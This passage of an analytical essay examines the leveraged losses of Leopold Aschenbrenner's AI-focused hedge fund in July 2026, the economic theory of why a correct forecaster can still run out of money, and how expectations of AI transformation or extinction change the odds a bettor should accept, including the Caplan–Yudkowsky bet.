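Aschenbrenner's fund used leverage, meaning its positions were larger than its investors' own money. At the start of July, it owned $1.60 of assets and was short another $1 for every dollar of capital, according to figures from his November letter repeated in Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*. The German article gives a much higher figure of about $4 in shares per dollar of capital.

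Both could be right about different days, because losses increase leverage. If the holdings lost a quarter of their value while the shorts stayed flat, the fund would lose 40 cents of each dollar of capital. The remaining 60 cents would support $1.20 of holdings and $1 of shorts, which together are about 3.7 times the fund's capital.

The fund's holdings fell sharply in July, with SK Hynix and Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, dropping by 55% to 65%. Aschenbrenner had shorted Micron, an American memory maker, but its shares fell only about 30%, which limited how much the short offset these losses. Shares in some of the software and outsourcing companies he had shorted, including Workday and Cognizant, rose by 30% to 50%. According to Freedom Bunker, his puts didn't help much either, because he had bought them on the companies that fell least.

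By 22 July the fund had lost 31% that month, before fees. In a letter dated 24 July, Aschenbrenner reported the 439% gain to the end of June and admitted that the fund had "not been immune" to market swings, according to Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. He also said the falls had created attractive opportunities and invited investors to add money from 1 August, Hedgeweek reported.

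As prices kept falling, the fund's banks made margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. If a borrower doesn't meet them, the lender can sell the borrower's positions. The fund hurried to raise cash, according to 张's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Late on Wednesday 29 July it agreed to sell its stake in Anthropic, then still a private company, for $3.5 billion, but it backed out the next morning. Instead it sold about $16 billion of publicly traded positions to Citadel, Ken Griffin's firm, at a discount.

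Sen and Saini (2026), writing for Reuters, called this the bulk of the fund's stock portfolio. According to the extracts from the November letter, the fund closed every short position and sold half its public shares in the deal. The shares it sold rose by at least 20% that day, according to the German article. Hedgeweek (2026) reported that Citadel's flagship fund gained 5.9% in July, partly because of the purchase.

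Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors again that Thursday. "We let you down this month," he told them, and he took full responsibility. He said shares publicly associated with the fund had come under growing pressure, which he compared to "a bank run: vulnerability begetting more vulnerability", and he partly blamed short sellers who had targeted the fund's holdings. Just as depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because they expect others to, traders who knew what the fund owned and expected it to sell had a reason to sell first.

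The fund had lost 67% in the month but was still up about 80% for the year. A gain of 439% turns $100 into $539, and a 67% loss then reduces that to about $178. Until Anthropic's shares began trading in November, this result depended partly on the fund's estimates of the value of its private holdings, which made up most of the $10 billion it had left.

In his longer letter of 24 November, Aschenbrenner wrote that AI shares had fallen so far that July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown" in any case. By that standard, each $100 in the fund at the end of June should have fallen to $50 or less, but investors were left with $33. He blamed how he had constructed the fund and didn't retract his forecast about AI. He also wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong.

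### The fund after July

The sale removed all the fund's borrowing. The shares and options it kept were fully paid for, so no lender could force it to sell them, according to Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year after fees at the end of September, and that about 70% of its portfolio was in public shares once Anthropic had listed.

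A 13F filing on 16 November showed that the fund had begun to rebuild. At the end of September it owned $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian neocloud, and these made up over 80% of the value of its reported shares. It also held call options on Nebius, the memory maker Sandisk, the power company Bloom Energy and a fund of memory shares. SharonAI then fell 58% in October, during the autumn sell-off, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). The filing doesn't show whether the fund still held its SharonAI shares then, but if it kept them all, it lost about $256 million on them that month.

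Aschenbrenner's forecasts have become bolder since the crash. He now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, in 2028. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI will together have annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and that Anthropic alone could reach $1.2 trillion. Even under heavy restrictions on AI, he expects Anthropic to reach $420 billion. He says professional investors expect between $120 billion and $200 billion. Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2027 should therefore be a much better test of his view against theirs than its share price.

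He has stopped shorting shares for now. But Namrata Sen reported in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that he expects the fund could eventually short and borrow again at lower levels.

### What the same shares would have earned without borrowing

Nobody outside the fund has the full list of its trades, so the return on its shares without borrowing can only be estimated. One method starts from the $1.60 of holdings per dollar of capital. Assume that the fund kept this ratio throughout the first half of 2026, buying more as its capital grew, and that its shorts broke even. To multiply the fund's capital by 5.39, the holdings themselves would have had to multiply by about

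5.39^(1/1.6) ≈ 2.9

which is a gain of roughly 185%. In July, a 67% loss at 1.6 times capital implies that the holdings fell by 67 / 1.6, or about 42%.

VARA, founded by Ben Hoskin and David Field, also invests in companies that should benefit from transformative AI, and it shared many of Aschenbrenner's holdings. Its AI fund was up almost 200% at the end of June and about 65% at the end of July, according to Hedgeweek, citing Bloomberg. VARA may have borrowed to invest too, so its results are only a rough comparison.

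| 2026 | January to June | July | January to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | +439% | −67% | about +80% |
| VARA's AI fund | almost +200% | about −45% | about +65% |
| Estimate for Aschenbrenner's holdings without borrowing | about +185% | about −42% | about +65% |

On this estimate, borrowing more than doubled the gain to June but had added almost nothing by the end of July. Someone who bought the same shares with only their own money would have had nearly the same result by then, without facing a margin call.

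The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the shorts lost 15% in July, the holdings fell by only about a third, and an unleveraged owner would have been up about 95% for the seven months. If the holdings averaged 2.5 times the fund's capital before July, that owner would have been up only about 14%. The holdings alone probably weren't as much as four times the fund's capital, because a fall of just 17% would then have caused the whole July loss, and the fund's best-known holdings fell two to four times as far.

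Over a longer period, some of the shares rose several times over, even without borrowing. The fund bought SK Hynix at around 180,000 won. The price reached 2.9 million won and then fell by almost two-thirds, to about six times the purchase price. Sandisk rose from $11 to $292 and then fell to just under $80, about seven times its starting price. But these were two of Aschenbrenner's best choices, and Kioxia had fallen 80% from its peak.

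### Whether the gains support the forecast

Leverage can only multiply a gain in the underlying shares, and few shares in any market rise sixteenfold, as SK Hynix did. Aschenbrenner publicly argued in 2024 that AI would need far more chips and power than people expected, and he was right. The gains are good evidence that investors had underrated that demand.

They are much weaker evidence for AGI by 2027 or superintelligence in 2028. Someone who expected a huge building boom now and AGI in 2045 would have bought the same memory shares and made the same money. The fund's many positions also don't count as many successful predictions, because most of them depended on data-centre spending and so rose together and then fell together. VARA's similar results suggest that anyone who had bet heavily on AI hardware that year would have seemed very skilled in June.

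Aschenbrenner had advantages besides his forecast. According to his letter, his fund arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix. He is also married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive, though he wrote that the couple never discuss confidential company information. Even so, a reader who fully agreed with his essay would have known much less about the industry than he did.

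Aschenbrenner's reputation may have moved prices too. According to The Free Press, investors studied his filings to buy what he was buying. SharonAI's shares rose more than 50% within days of the November letter spreading. If imitators pushed up the prices of the fund's holdings, some of its gains came from people believing him and aren't evidence that he was right. The publicity worked against him in July, when traders knew which shares he might have to sell.

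It is just as hard to tell what the July loss shows about AI. Aschenbrenner says the crash had no fundamental cause, and prices jumped on the day of the sale, which suggests that pressure on the fund had pushed them down. The investor Shay Boloor argued that Microsoft's results showed continuing demand for chips, memory and data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *The Hidden Reason Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Fund Was Forced To Unwind*. But AI infrastructure shares fell again in October, after the fund had repaid its loans, so the fund's troubles can't fully explain investors' doubts.

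How successful the forecast looks depends more on the choice of dates than on any of these considerations. By the end of September 2026, $100 invested in the fund at the start of 2025 had grown to about $550. The same amount invested at the start of 2026 had grown to about $189, and $100 invested at the end of June had shrunk to $35.

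## Why a forecaster who is right can run out of money first

Aschenbrenner's fund had to sell about $16 billion of positions in July 2026, long before anyone could check his forecast of superintelligence in 2028. Traders describe this danger with the saying "markets can remain irrational longer than you can remain solvent." They usually credit it to the economist John Maynard Keynes, but the Keynes scholar Donald Moggridge told the journalist Jason Zweig that there was "no evidence" for the attribution (Zweig, in *Keynes*). The earliest known printed version is in a February 1993 Forbes column by the financial analyst A. Gary Shilling (Ritholtz, *Assume Nothing; Question Everything; Verify All*, 2019). By January 1999 someone on an investors' message board was attributing it to Keynes, according to the phrase collector Popik.

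Keynes wrote in 1936 that an investor who relies on long-term expectations runs greater risks than one who tries to guess what the crowd will do. But an investor can run out of money even in a perfectly rational market, because lenders and brokers judge a position by today's price.

### Leverage and margin calls

An investor who has $25, borrows $75 and buys $100 of shares has leverage of 4. If the shares fall 25%, they are worth $75, and the investor owes all of it to the lender. In general, a fall of 1/*L* wipes out an investor with leverage of *L*.

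A lender will usually act sooner. If it requires the investor's own money to stay above 15% of the value of the shares, the margin call comes after a fall of about 12%. Selling shares to keep leverage at 4 doesn't fully solve the problem. After a 10% fall the shares are worth $90, the investor has $15 left, and leverage has risen to 6. To get back to 4, the investor has to sell $30 of shares, a third of the holding. If the share price then returns to where it started, the investor has about $21.70, 13% less than the original $25.

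Short sellers face margin calls when the price rises. Suppose someone shorts a share at $100, leaves the $100 from the sale with the broker, and adds $50 of their own as collateral. The account holds $150, and the short seller owes a share worth *P*. If the broker requires the difference to be at least 30% of *P*, the margin call comes when

150 − *P* = 0.3 × *P*

which gives *P* = 150 / 1.3, or about $115.

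Now let the share go from $100 to $200 and then to $50. The short seller was right that it was overpriced, but the result depends on how much money they had available on the way up:

| Short seller's own money | Price at which it runs out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $115 | $15 loss |
| $100 | $154 | $54 loss |
| $150 | $192 | $92 loss |
| $170 | never | $50 gain |

Adding money to meet the margin calls increases the loss, unless the short seller can add enough to last until the peak. The table also assumes that the broker can close the position at the stated price. If the share jumped from $100 to $200 overnight, the short seller with $50 would lose all of it and owe another $50.

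These numbers aren't extreme for AI shares. Someone who shorted Nvidia at $187 at the end of September 2025, on the same terms, would have had a margin call at about $216. By the record high of about $240 in October 2026, they would have had to add roughly $32 of collateral per share. Otherwise the broker could have closed the position, six weeks before it would have shown a 33% profit. The short sellers of Nebius whokept their positions through about $6 billion of losses could profit from October's fall only because they could afford to keep them open.

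### Why informed traders hold back

The efficient market hypothesis depends on informed traders correcting wrong prices. One way they do this is arbitrage, which means buying something and selling something nearly identical at a higher price. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how even a simple case can go wrong. Two identical futures contracts, which are agreements to trade German government bonds at a later date, are priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first and sells the second, putting up 6,500 marks as security. If the prices meet, the trader earns 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader has to pay the exchange 5,000 marks at once. A trader without the cash has to close the position at a loss, even though the prices are certain to meet in the end.

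The gap can widen because other traders are acting on bad information. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, call people who trade on worthless information as if it were useful "noise traders". Someone who shorts an overpriced share may have to buy it back after noise traders have become even more enthusiastic and pushed its price higher.

Their model isolates this risk by removing every other one. It has two assets that pay exactly the same fixed dividend forever. The safe asset always costs 1. The other is in limited supply, and its price depends on who wants it. Investors live for two periods, buying when young and selling to the next generation when old. The price of the second asset is then

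*p* = 1 + *μ*(*e* − *ē*)/(1 + *r*) + *μē*/*r* − 2*γμ*²*σ*²/[*r*(1 + *r*)²]

where

- *μ* is the share of investors who are noise traders;
- *e* is how much they currently overestimate the next price, *ē* is their average error and *σ*² is its variance;
- *r* is the dividend;
- *γ* is how much investors dislike risk.

The second term is the effect of the noise traders' current mood, and the third is that of their usual optimism or pessimism. The last term is a discount that investors demand because the mood might worsen before they sell. Suppose that half of the investors are noise traders who are right on average, with *r* = 5%, *γ* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The price then averages 9% below 1 and typically moves about 5% either way, even though the dividend is certain.

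In this model, irrational traders can earn more on average than rational investors, because they hold more of the risky asset and therefore collect more of the discount. Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama had argued that irrational traders can't distort prices for long because they lose money to rational ones and disappear. The model's result depends on rational investors having to sell soon, since someone who could hold the cheap asset forever would collect the dividends. It therefore applies most directly to forecasters who have loans to repay or clients who can leave.

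Shleifer and Vishny focus on a fund manager's clients. A client who doesn't understand a trade sees only the loss, and can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent. It is reasonable for the client to withdraw money, even if the trade has become more attractive.

In a numerical example from "The Limits of Arbitrage", an asset is worth 1, but pessimistic noise traders push its price down to 0.9, even though fund managers have spent all 0.2 of their clients' money on it. The noise traders then become more pessimistic, and the price falls to 0.764. The funds lose about 0.030, and clients withdraw another 0.006. Buying the asset would now bring a gain of 31% instead of 11%, but the managers have to sell some of it to pay the clients who are withdrawing.

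The withdrawals do little damage in that example, because clients take out only 20 cents for every dollar lost. The following table applies the same equations to more nervous clients, again assuming that the managers start fully invested:

| Extra withdrawal per $1 lost | Price after the second shock | Money left in the funds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.771 | 0.171 |
| $0.20 | 0.764 | 0.164 |
| $1 | 0.720 | 0.120 |
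| $2 | 0.600 | nothing |

In the last row, the funds' own selling pushes the price down until they have no money left. The price still returns to 1 in the final period, but the managers who knew this would happen no longer own anything by then.

Careful managers might keep some cash in reserve. In the original example, this is worthwhile if the chance of a second shock is above 35%. But managers who hold back also do less to correct the price at first. Shleifer and Vishny add that lenders often get their money out before clients can, and that a manager may sell voluntarily for fear of future withdrawals.

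In Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), a bubble can last even though informed traders together have enough money to burst it. A share price at first grows quickly for good reasons, then at some unknown moment starts to exceed what the company is worth. Traders notice this one after another, and none knows how many noticed earlier. The price crashes when enough of them have sold.

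A trader who sells immediately misses the gains from the rest of the boom. Suppose the share rises 3% a month while the boom lasts and would drop 40% in a crash. If we ignore interest, holding the share for another month is profitable on average when the chance of a crash that month is below 3/43, or about 7%. It can therefore be sensible to own a share even when certain that it is overpriced. If everyone reasons like this, the bubble can continue long after they have all recognised it.

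Sceptics in Shleifer and Vishny's model need more money, but here they need a signal of when the others will sell. A public news story can provide one even if it contains little information. This could be one reason such a large fall followed the report about OpenAI's revenue in October 2026.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

The rise and fall of internet shares between 1998 and 2000 gives some evidence about which of these theories describes real traders. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, collected the 13F filings of 53 hedge fund managers from those years. They defined technology shares as the 20% of Nasdaq shares with the highest price-to-sales ratios. These shares roughly quadrupled in the two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year.

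At the peak in March 2000, these shares made up 31% of hedge funds' reported holdings, compared with 21% of the whole market. If the funds had been correcting the price, they should have owned few of these shares. They had raised the proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, just before the last part of the boom.

Because 13F filings leave out short sales, Brunnermeier and Nagel also compared the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares. A fund that was secretly short should have done badly when technology did well, but the five largest managers' funds tended to gain. Specialist short sellers were an exception, but they managed only about 0.3% of hedge fund money and didn't target technology in particular until after July 1999.

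The funds may have been skilled at timing their sales. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked, and 0.40% by the end of the quarter in which it peaked. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% in the following quarter. This fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's account better than theories in which informed traders are merely too afraid to short. But the study covers only 12 quarters, and the 4.5% is significant only at the 10% level, so some of the apparent skill could be luck.

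Buying technology shares during the bubble wasn't safe either. Stan Druckenmiller, who warned about Nvidia's profit margins in 2026, was running George Soros's Quantum Fund in 1999. That spring he bet too early that the bubble would burst. That autumn Soros's firm had about 60% of its reported shares in technology, up from less than 20% a few months before. After the crash Druckenmiller said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." He resigned in April 2000.

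Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy technology shares, and he announced the closure of his funds on 30 March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. He said the rush into internet shares had caused the losses on his own, cheaper shares (Karchmer, 2000, *Tiger Management closes*). His closing letter said that $8.8 million had grown to $21 billion in 18 years, with an average return of 31.7% a year (CNN, 2000). At that rate, $8.8 million would have become only about $1.25 billion. Most of the $21 billion must therefore have come from money that clients added later, which they could also withdraw.

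Tiger's clients withdrew $7.7 billion from August 1998 onwards. Its assets fell from $21 billion to $6 billion in about the same period, so roughly half of the decline came from withdrawals and the rest from investment losses. In October 1999 Tiger lengthened the notice clients had to give from three months to six. One of its main funds still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of that year.

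Economists often use Tiger to illustrate Shleifer and Vishny's theory, and the timing fits well. Robertson was right about the technology bubble, but his view of technology can't alone explain how he lost so much money. A losing bet on the Japanese yen had also driven clients away in 1998, according to Fortune (2022), and Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate that one Tiger fund had only a small short position in technology.

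### A mispricing that anyone could see

The example of 3Com avoids an objection to the earlier stories, that nobody knew in 1999 what internet companies were worth, because the mispricing can be seen by comparing two share prices. In March 2000, 3Com, a network-equipment company, sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders. At the end of Palm's first day of trading, the owner of one 3Com share could expect Palm shares worth about $145, but the 3Com share itself cost $81.81. Investors were therefore valuing everything else 3Com owned at about minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total, as Chicago Booth's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* describes.

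To profit from this, a trader could buy one 3Com share, short $145 of Palm, and close the short with the Palm shares that 3Com later handed out. The trader would keep the difference and get the rest of 3Com for nothing. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal pointed out the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for months.

*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) argues that Palm stayed overpriced because its shares were hard to short. Borrowing them was expensive and sometimes impossible. Option prices reflected the same cost, so a sceptic couldn't avoid it by buying puts. A price can therefore stay obviously wrong without offering a profitable trade. An investor who thinks an AI company is overpriced would need to know what it costs to borrow the shares before judging other sceptics foolish or timid for not shorting them.

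### How much to stake

Forecasters can reduce the danger of ruin by betting less. The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets:

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

Here *f* is the fraction of wealth to stake, *p* is the chance of winning, and *b* is the amount won per dollar staked. Someone who thinks fast growth has a 35% chance and can bet on it at 4:1 should stake 0.35 − 0.65/4, or about 19% of their wealth. The $60,000 on the fast-growth side of the August 2026 wager would be the right stake for a single bettor with that belief and $320,000.

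The formula comes from maximising the average logarithm of wealth,

*p* × ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

The logarithm matters because gains and losses multiply. Losing half of one's money and then gaining half of what is left leaves three quarters of the original amount. A bettor who stakes everything each time will eventually lose it all, however good the odds, unless they are certain to win.

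The rule requires the true probability, which nobody has, and overconfident bettors stake too much. The table shows how fast wealth would grow per bet over a long series at 4:1:

| Bettor's belief | Stake | If the true chance is 20% | If it is 25% | If it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | −0.7% | +0.7% | +3.7% |
| 35% | 19% | −5.3% | −1.6% | +6.3% |
| 60% | 50% | −28% | −22% | −6.4% |

At 4:1, a bettor breaks even if the chance of winning is 20%. A bettor who thinks the chance is 35% when it is really 25% has therefore found a profitable bet, but still loses money in the long run by staking too much on it. The bettor in the last row loses money even if the true chance is 35%, well above the 20% needed to break even.

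Many gamblers stake half of what the rule recommends. In this example, someone who believes the chance is 35% would stake about 9% of their money. If that belief is correct, their wealth grows by 4.9% a bet instead of 6.3%. If the true chance is only 25%, it still grows slightly. Halving the stake gives up less than a quarter of the growth when the forecast is right, so it is sensible for anyone whose probabilities are guesses.

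The Kelly rule for shares sets leverage equal to the expected yearly return above the interest rate, divided by the variance of the return. If an AI share typically swings by 60% a year, the variance is 0.36. Leverage of 1.6 then requires an expected return of about 58% a year above interest, and leverage of 4 requires about 144%. Under this rule, even an investor who is very optimistic about AI should often not borrow at all.

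The rule is less helpful for a single bet on AGI, because luck evens out only over a long series of bets. Buying ten AI shares doesn't create such a series, since they tend to fall together. A forecaster who applies the rule to each share separately may stake several times the right amount on what is effectively one bet.

### What protection costs

Staying solvent by other means also costs money, or limits what the forecaster can bet on.

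Someone who buys shares without borrowing gives up the extra gain from leverage, but can hold the shares through any fall as long as they don't need the money. A sceptic has no equally safe way to short a share. In the first table above, even a short seller who puts up the full $100 runs out of money when the price reaches $154. Quiggin (2003), in *Chasing quotes*, therefore advises people who spot a bubble not to own the overpriced assets. This is good advice for protecting savings, but a sceptic who follows it earns nothing extra for being right and does little to show others how strongly they hold their view.

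Puts let the sceptic survive the rise from $100 to $200 and profit from the same forecast on which the short seller with $50 of collateral lost money. Suppose a one-year put with a strike price equal to the share price costs 20% of that price, which is about what the Black–Scholes formula gives for a share with annual volatility of 50%. The sceptic loses $20 when the share doubles in the first year, then pays $40 for a new put with a strike price of $200. If the share falls to $50 by the end of the second year, the put pays $150, for a total profit of $90.

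But waiting is expensive. If the share stays at $100 for two years and falls to $50 only at the end of the third, the sceptic spends $60 on premiums to collect $50. Puts with lower strike prices are cheaper, but they pay only if the share falls further. Longer-dated puts cost more and still expire. Burry's Palantir puts, for example, would pay nothing if the shares first fell below $50 in 2028.

A forecaster can also pair a short position with a holding of shares that should do better, which protects against a general rise or fall in the market. Both sides can still lose money at once, as happened to Aschenbrenner's chip and software positions, and the forecaster needs collateral throughout. The best pairs are nearly identical assets, such as the two bond contracts. Brunnermeier and Nagel note that internet shares had no close substitute that could offset a short position in the whole industry.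 It is hard to think of one for AI shares today.

Some hedge funds ask clients to lock in their money for one to three years, but Shleifer and Vishny point out that clients then risk being stuck with a bad manager. A lock-up also doesn't stop a lender from making a margin call, and a longer notice period didn't save Tiger. Burry avoided the problem of nervous clients by managing only his own money, which leaves him with less to invest.

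By these standards the August 2026 growth wager is unusually safe, because a change in opinions about AI can't force either side out before 2033. But an investor who wanted a position worth billions couldn't rely on an informal agreement.

### When being "early" is just an excuse

Any forecaster who loses money can say that the market is irrational and will eventually prove them right. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and American shares rose 105% over the next four years, according to the headline of Colvin's *Back in the ’90s a Fed chief warned about ‘irrational exuberance’* (2025). When shares reached the bottom of the following crash in October 2002, the S&P 500 was still slightly higher than on the day of his speech, so someone who had shorted it that day would have lost money even if they could have met every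 margin call. People often say that Greenspan was right but early, but by that test shares weren't too expensive in 1996. He may still have been right that a bubble would come.

Famous examples are also a biased sample. People remember Robertson because technology shares crashed soon after he gave up. They have mostly forgotten managers who closed their funds after betting against companies that went on to do well.

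In *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, Brav, Heaton and Li (2010) tested whether risk stops informed traders from correcting share prices. If it does, known pricing errors should be larger among shares whose individual price swings make them riskier to bet on. They found strong support for this among overpriced shares, but none among underpriced ones. This makes sense, because a buyer of an underpriced share can keep it without borrowing shares or posting collateral. The result suggests more scepticism towards an unleveraged AI investor who blames an irrational market for years of poor returns than towards a short seller who does the same. However, a test across many shares can't show who is right about one company.

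The excuse of having been right but too early is testable only if the forecaster commits to some details before the price moves. They should say what evidence other than the share price will show whether they were right, such as write-offs of old chips or Anthropic's revenue, and by what date. They should also say how far the price might move against them first, and show that their position could survive it. If a sceptic says that a share will probably double before it crashes, but shorts it with only enough collateral for a 15% rise, either the forecast or the trade is a mistake.

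Probabilities show how much a loss should change the forecaster's mind. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that a share is in a bubble. They write down that the share has a 10% chance of doubling this year if they are right, and a 30% chance if they are wrong. If it doubles, they should now be only

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 57%

sure. They can still reasonably expect a crash, but they can't claim that the loss was irrelevant. Had they given a doubling the same chance in both cases, it would have told them nothing.

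A forecaster who gives a crash a 20% chance each year should expect five years without one about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is about 33%. The chance of ten years without a crash is only about 11%, so by then the forecaster should seriously consider that the yearly estimate was too high.

Aschenbrenner's claim that his fund should have lost at least half its value in July anyway doesn't meet this standard, because he made it in November. If he had written to investors in June with the probability of such a fall and a plan for surviving it, they could have judged whether he had been unlucky or had misjudged the risk.

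## Whether winnings are worth anything if AI transforms or ends the world

A forecaster who meets every margin call and turns out to be right may still have little use for the money. Nobody can collect if AI kills everyone, and the winner will need the money least if AI makes everyone rich. People who expect either outcome may therefore refuse odds that look generous, and their opponents can easily mistake the refusal for doubt about the forecast.

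### How much a dollar would matter

The three people on the fast-growth side of the August 2026 wager would win $80,000 each if they shared the $240,000 equally. To someone whose income had grown tenfold, that might matter about as much as $8,000 does today. The stakes rise with consumer prices, but this only preserves what the money can buy, not how much it matters to a richer winner.

The opposite could also happen. If AI systems did nearly all work for less than a person can live on, wages would collapse and income would go to the owners of shares, land and data centres. Someone who had lived on a salary could become poorer during the largest boom in history, and $80,000 might then be their only capital. At a 30% annual return, it would bring in $24,000 a year.

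A boom in output might not make people richer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has bet that world output will change in an unprecedented way within 20 years. His opponent, Caplan, writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he promised to count goods that AI systems make in outer space and no human buys. Karnofsky could therefore win even if most people are no better off than today.

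Which argument applies depends on the bettor and what the money is for. Unless the government taxes and redistributes the new wealth, a worker without savings has more reason to want the winnings than a wealthy shareholder, who would gain from a boom anyway. Someone who wants to fund AI safety research has little use for money that arrives after a dangerous system has been built, even if they are alive and comfortable.

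### Correcting the odds

Suppose a dollar in the world where the bettor wins is worth *m* of today's dollars to them, and a dollar in the world where they lose is worth the same as today. At 4:1, they gain 4*m* with probability *p* and lose 1 with probability 1 − *p*. They should accept if

*p* × 4*m* ≥ 1 − *p*

which gives *p* ≥ 1/(1 + 4*m*).

The table assumes that someone who spends twice as much gets half the benefit from an extra dollar (*θ* = 1 in the Ramsey rule):

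| Bettor's situation if they win | *m* | Lowest *p* at which to accept 4:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as rich, because wages collapsed | 2 | 11% |
| As rich as today | 1 | 20% |
| 15% richer | 0.87 | 22% |
| Twice as rich | 0.5 | 33% |
| Ten times as rich | 0.1 | 71% |
| Dead | 0 | none |

A single year of 15% growth would win the August 2026 wager, so its 20% implied probability may need only a small correction. The correction would be much larger if the winners got their money only after several years of such growth.

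The same correction applies to the sceptic, who pays out in the world where a dollar matters less. If *m* is 0.5 for Moll, he should be willing to offer 4:1 even if he thinks fast growth has a 30% chance. Two people could even make this bet while agreeing about growth. If both put the chance of fast growth at 25%, but the optimist expects a dollar to keep its value if growth is fast and the sceptic expects it to lose half, both will think the bet is good.

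If all the traders in a prediction market agreed on *p* and *m*, the price of a $1 contract on the boom would be about

*pm*/(*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If there is a 50% chance of a boom that makes everyone ten times richer, the price is only 9 cents. An outsider who read that price as a probability would conclude that the traders thought the boom very unlikely.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) showed in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that an expert's other stakes in an event can affect the probability inferred from their choices. This problem affects lotteries, promissory notes and scoring rules (which pay experts according to the accuracy of their forecasts).

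Bettors can reduce it by changing the form of payment. Caplan and Barnett, for example, set the stakes of their bet as amounts of a share index. If the index and people's spending both rise tenfold, the winner gets ten times as many dollars, each worth a tenth as much, so the winnings keep their value. This works only if the index keeps up with spending and somebody still enforces the bet.

Another proposal is for pessimists to bet on events that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. They would then collect in a world where they expected to live long enough to spend the money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a moratorium passes costs 5 cents, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to the pessimist in that case. They should buy at any probability above 1/(1 + 19 × 3), or about 1.7%. But if such buyers pushed up the price, it would overstate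 the chance of a moratorium. It's also unclear when money would be most useful. If a policy removed the danger completely, for example, donations to AI safety would no longer be useful.

### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution for a bet on extinction is for the sceptic to pay at the start. The pessimist keeps the money if the world ends and repays a larger sum if it doesn't. A post on Econlib (2012) called this an "uninsurance policy", since the pessimist pays out only if things go well.

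The best-known example is a bet between Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. In January 2017 Caplan (2017) announced that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms of Caplan's bet. If any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", the world hasn't ended. Yudkowsky would therefore still owe the money after a disaster that killed nearly everyone. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI to destroy the world in a particular way, though he would almost certainly be unable to collect. If people still seem to be walking around, neither side can argue that an AI is deceiving them. Yudkowsky's heirs take over the debt if they inherit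 more than $200 from him.

Yudkowsky asked Caplan to mention that the bet was an attempt to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from being destroyed. A $100 bet made in that spirit is poor evidence of the exact probability Yudkowsky assigned to that outcome.

If a dollar were equally useful whenever it arrived, Yudkowsky would break even at a 50% chance of doom, where 100 = (1 − *p*) × 200. But money that doubles in 13 years grows at 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without the bet.

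### Why this is nearly a loan

A bank can't collect after the end of the world either. Suppose Yudkowsky could instead borrow $100 at a real interest rate *i* and repay everything in 2030. The bet costs him less than the loan if

(1 − *p*) × 200 < (1 − *p*) × 100 × (1 + *i*)^13

The factor 1 − *p* cancels from both sides, so the bet is cheaper only if *i* is above 5.5%. Someone should make the same choice between the two whether they give doom a 1% or a 99% chance. A pessimist gains from the bet only if its implied interest rate is below the rate at which they can borrow elsewhere.

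One reader calculated that a $100 loan at 6% would grow to $213 in 13 years, and concluded that the bet and the loan were practically the same. But the reader left out the bet's adjustment for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan about $276, so the loan would be clearly cheaper.

Someone with savings may not need either. If the savings earn a real return of 2%, withdrawing $100 to spend now means having $129 less in 2030, while taking the bet means having $200 less. The chance of doom again doesn't affect which option is better, only how much the person should want to spend now.

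The comparison with a bank loan isn't quite exact, because most borrowers repay monthly. Someone who expected the world to end in late 2029 would have repaid nearly all of an ordinary 13-year loan by then. They would do better with an interest-only mortgage with a large final payment, as a reader of the Econlib post suggested.

Prepaid bets are most useful to people who have run out of savings and can't get a loan. For them the chance of doom does matter, because without the bet they would have no extra money.

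### Whether the pessimist will repay

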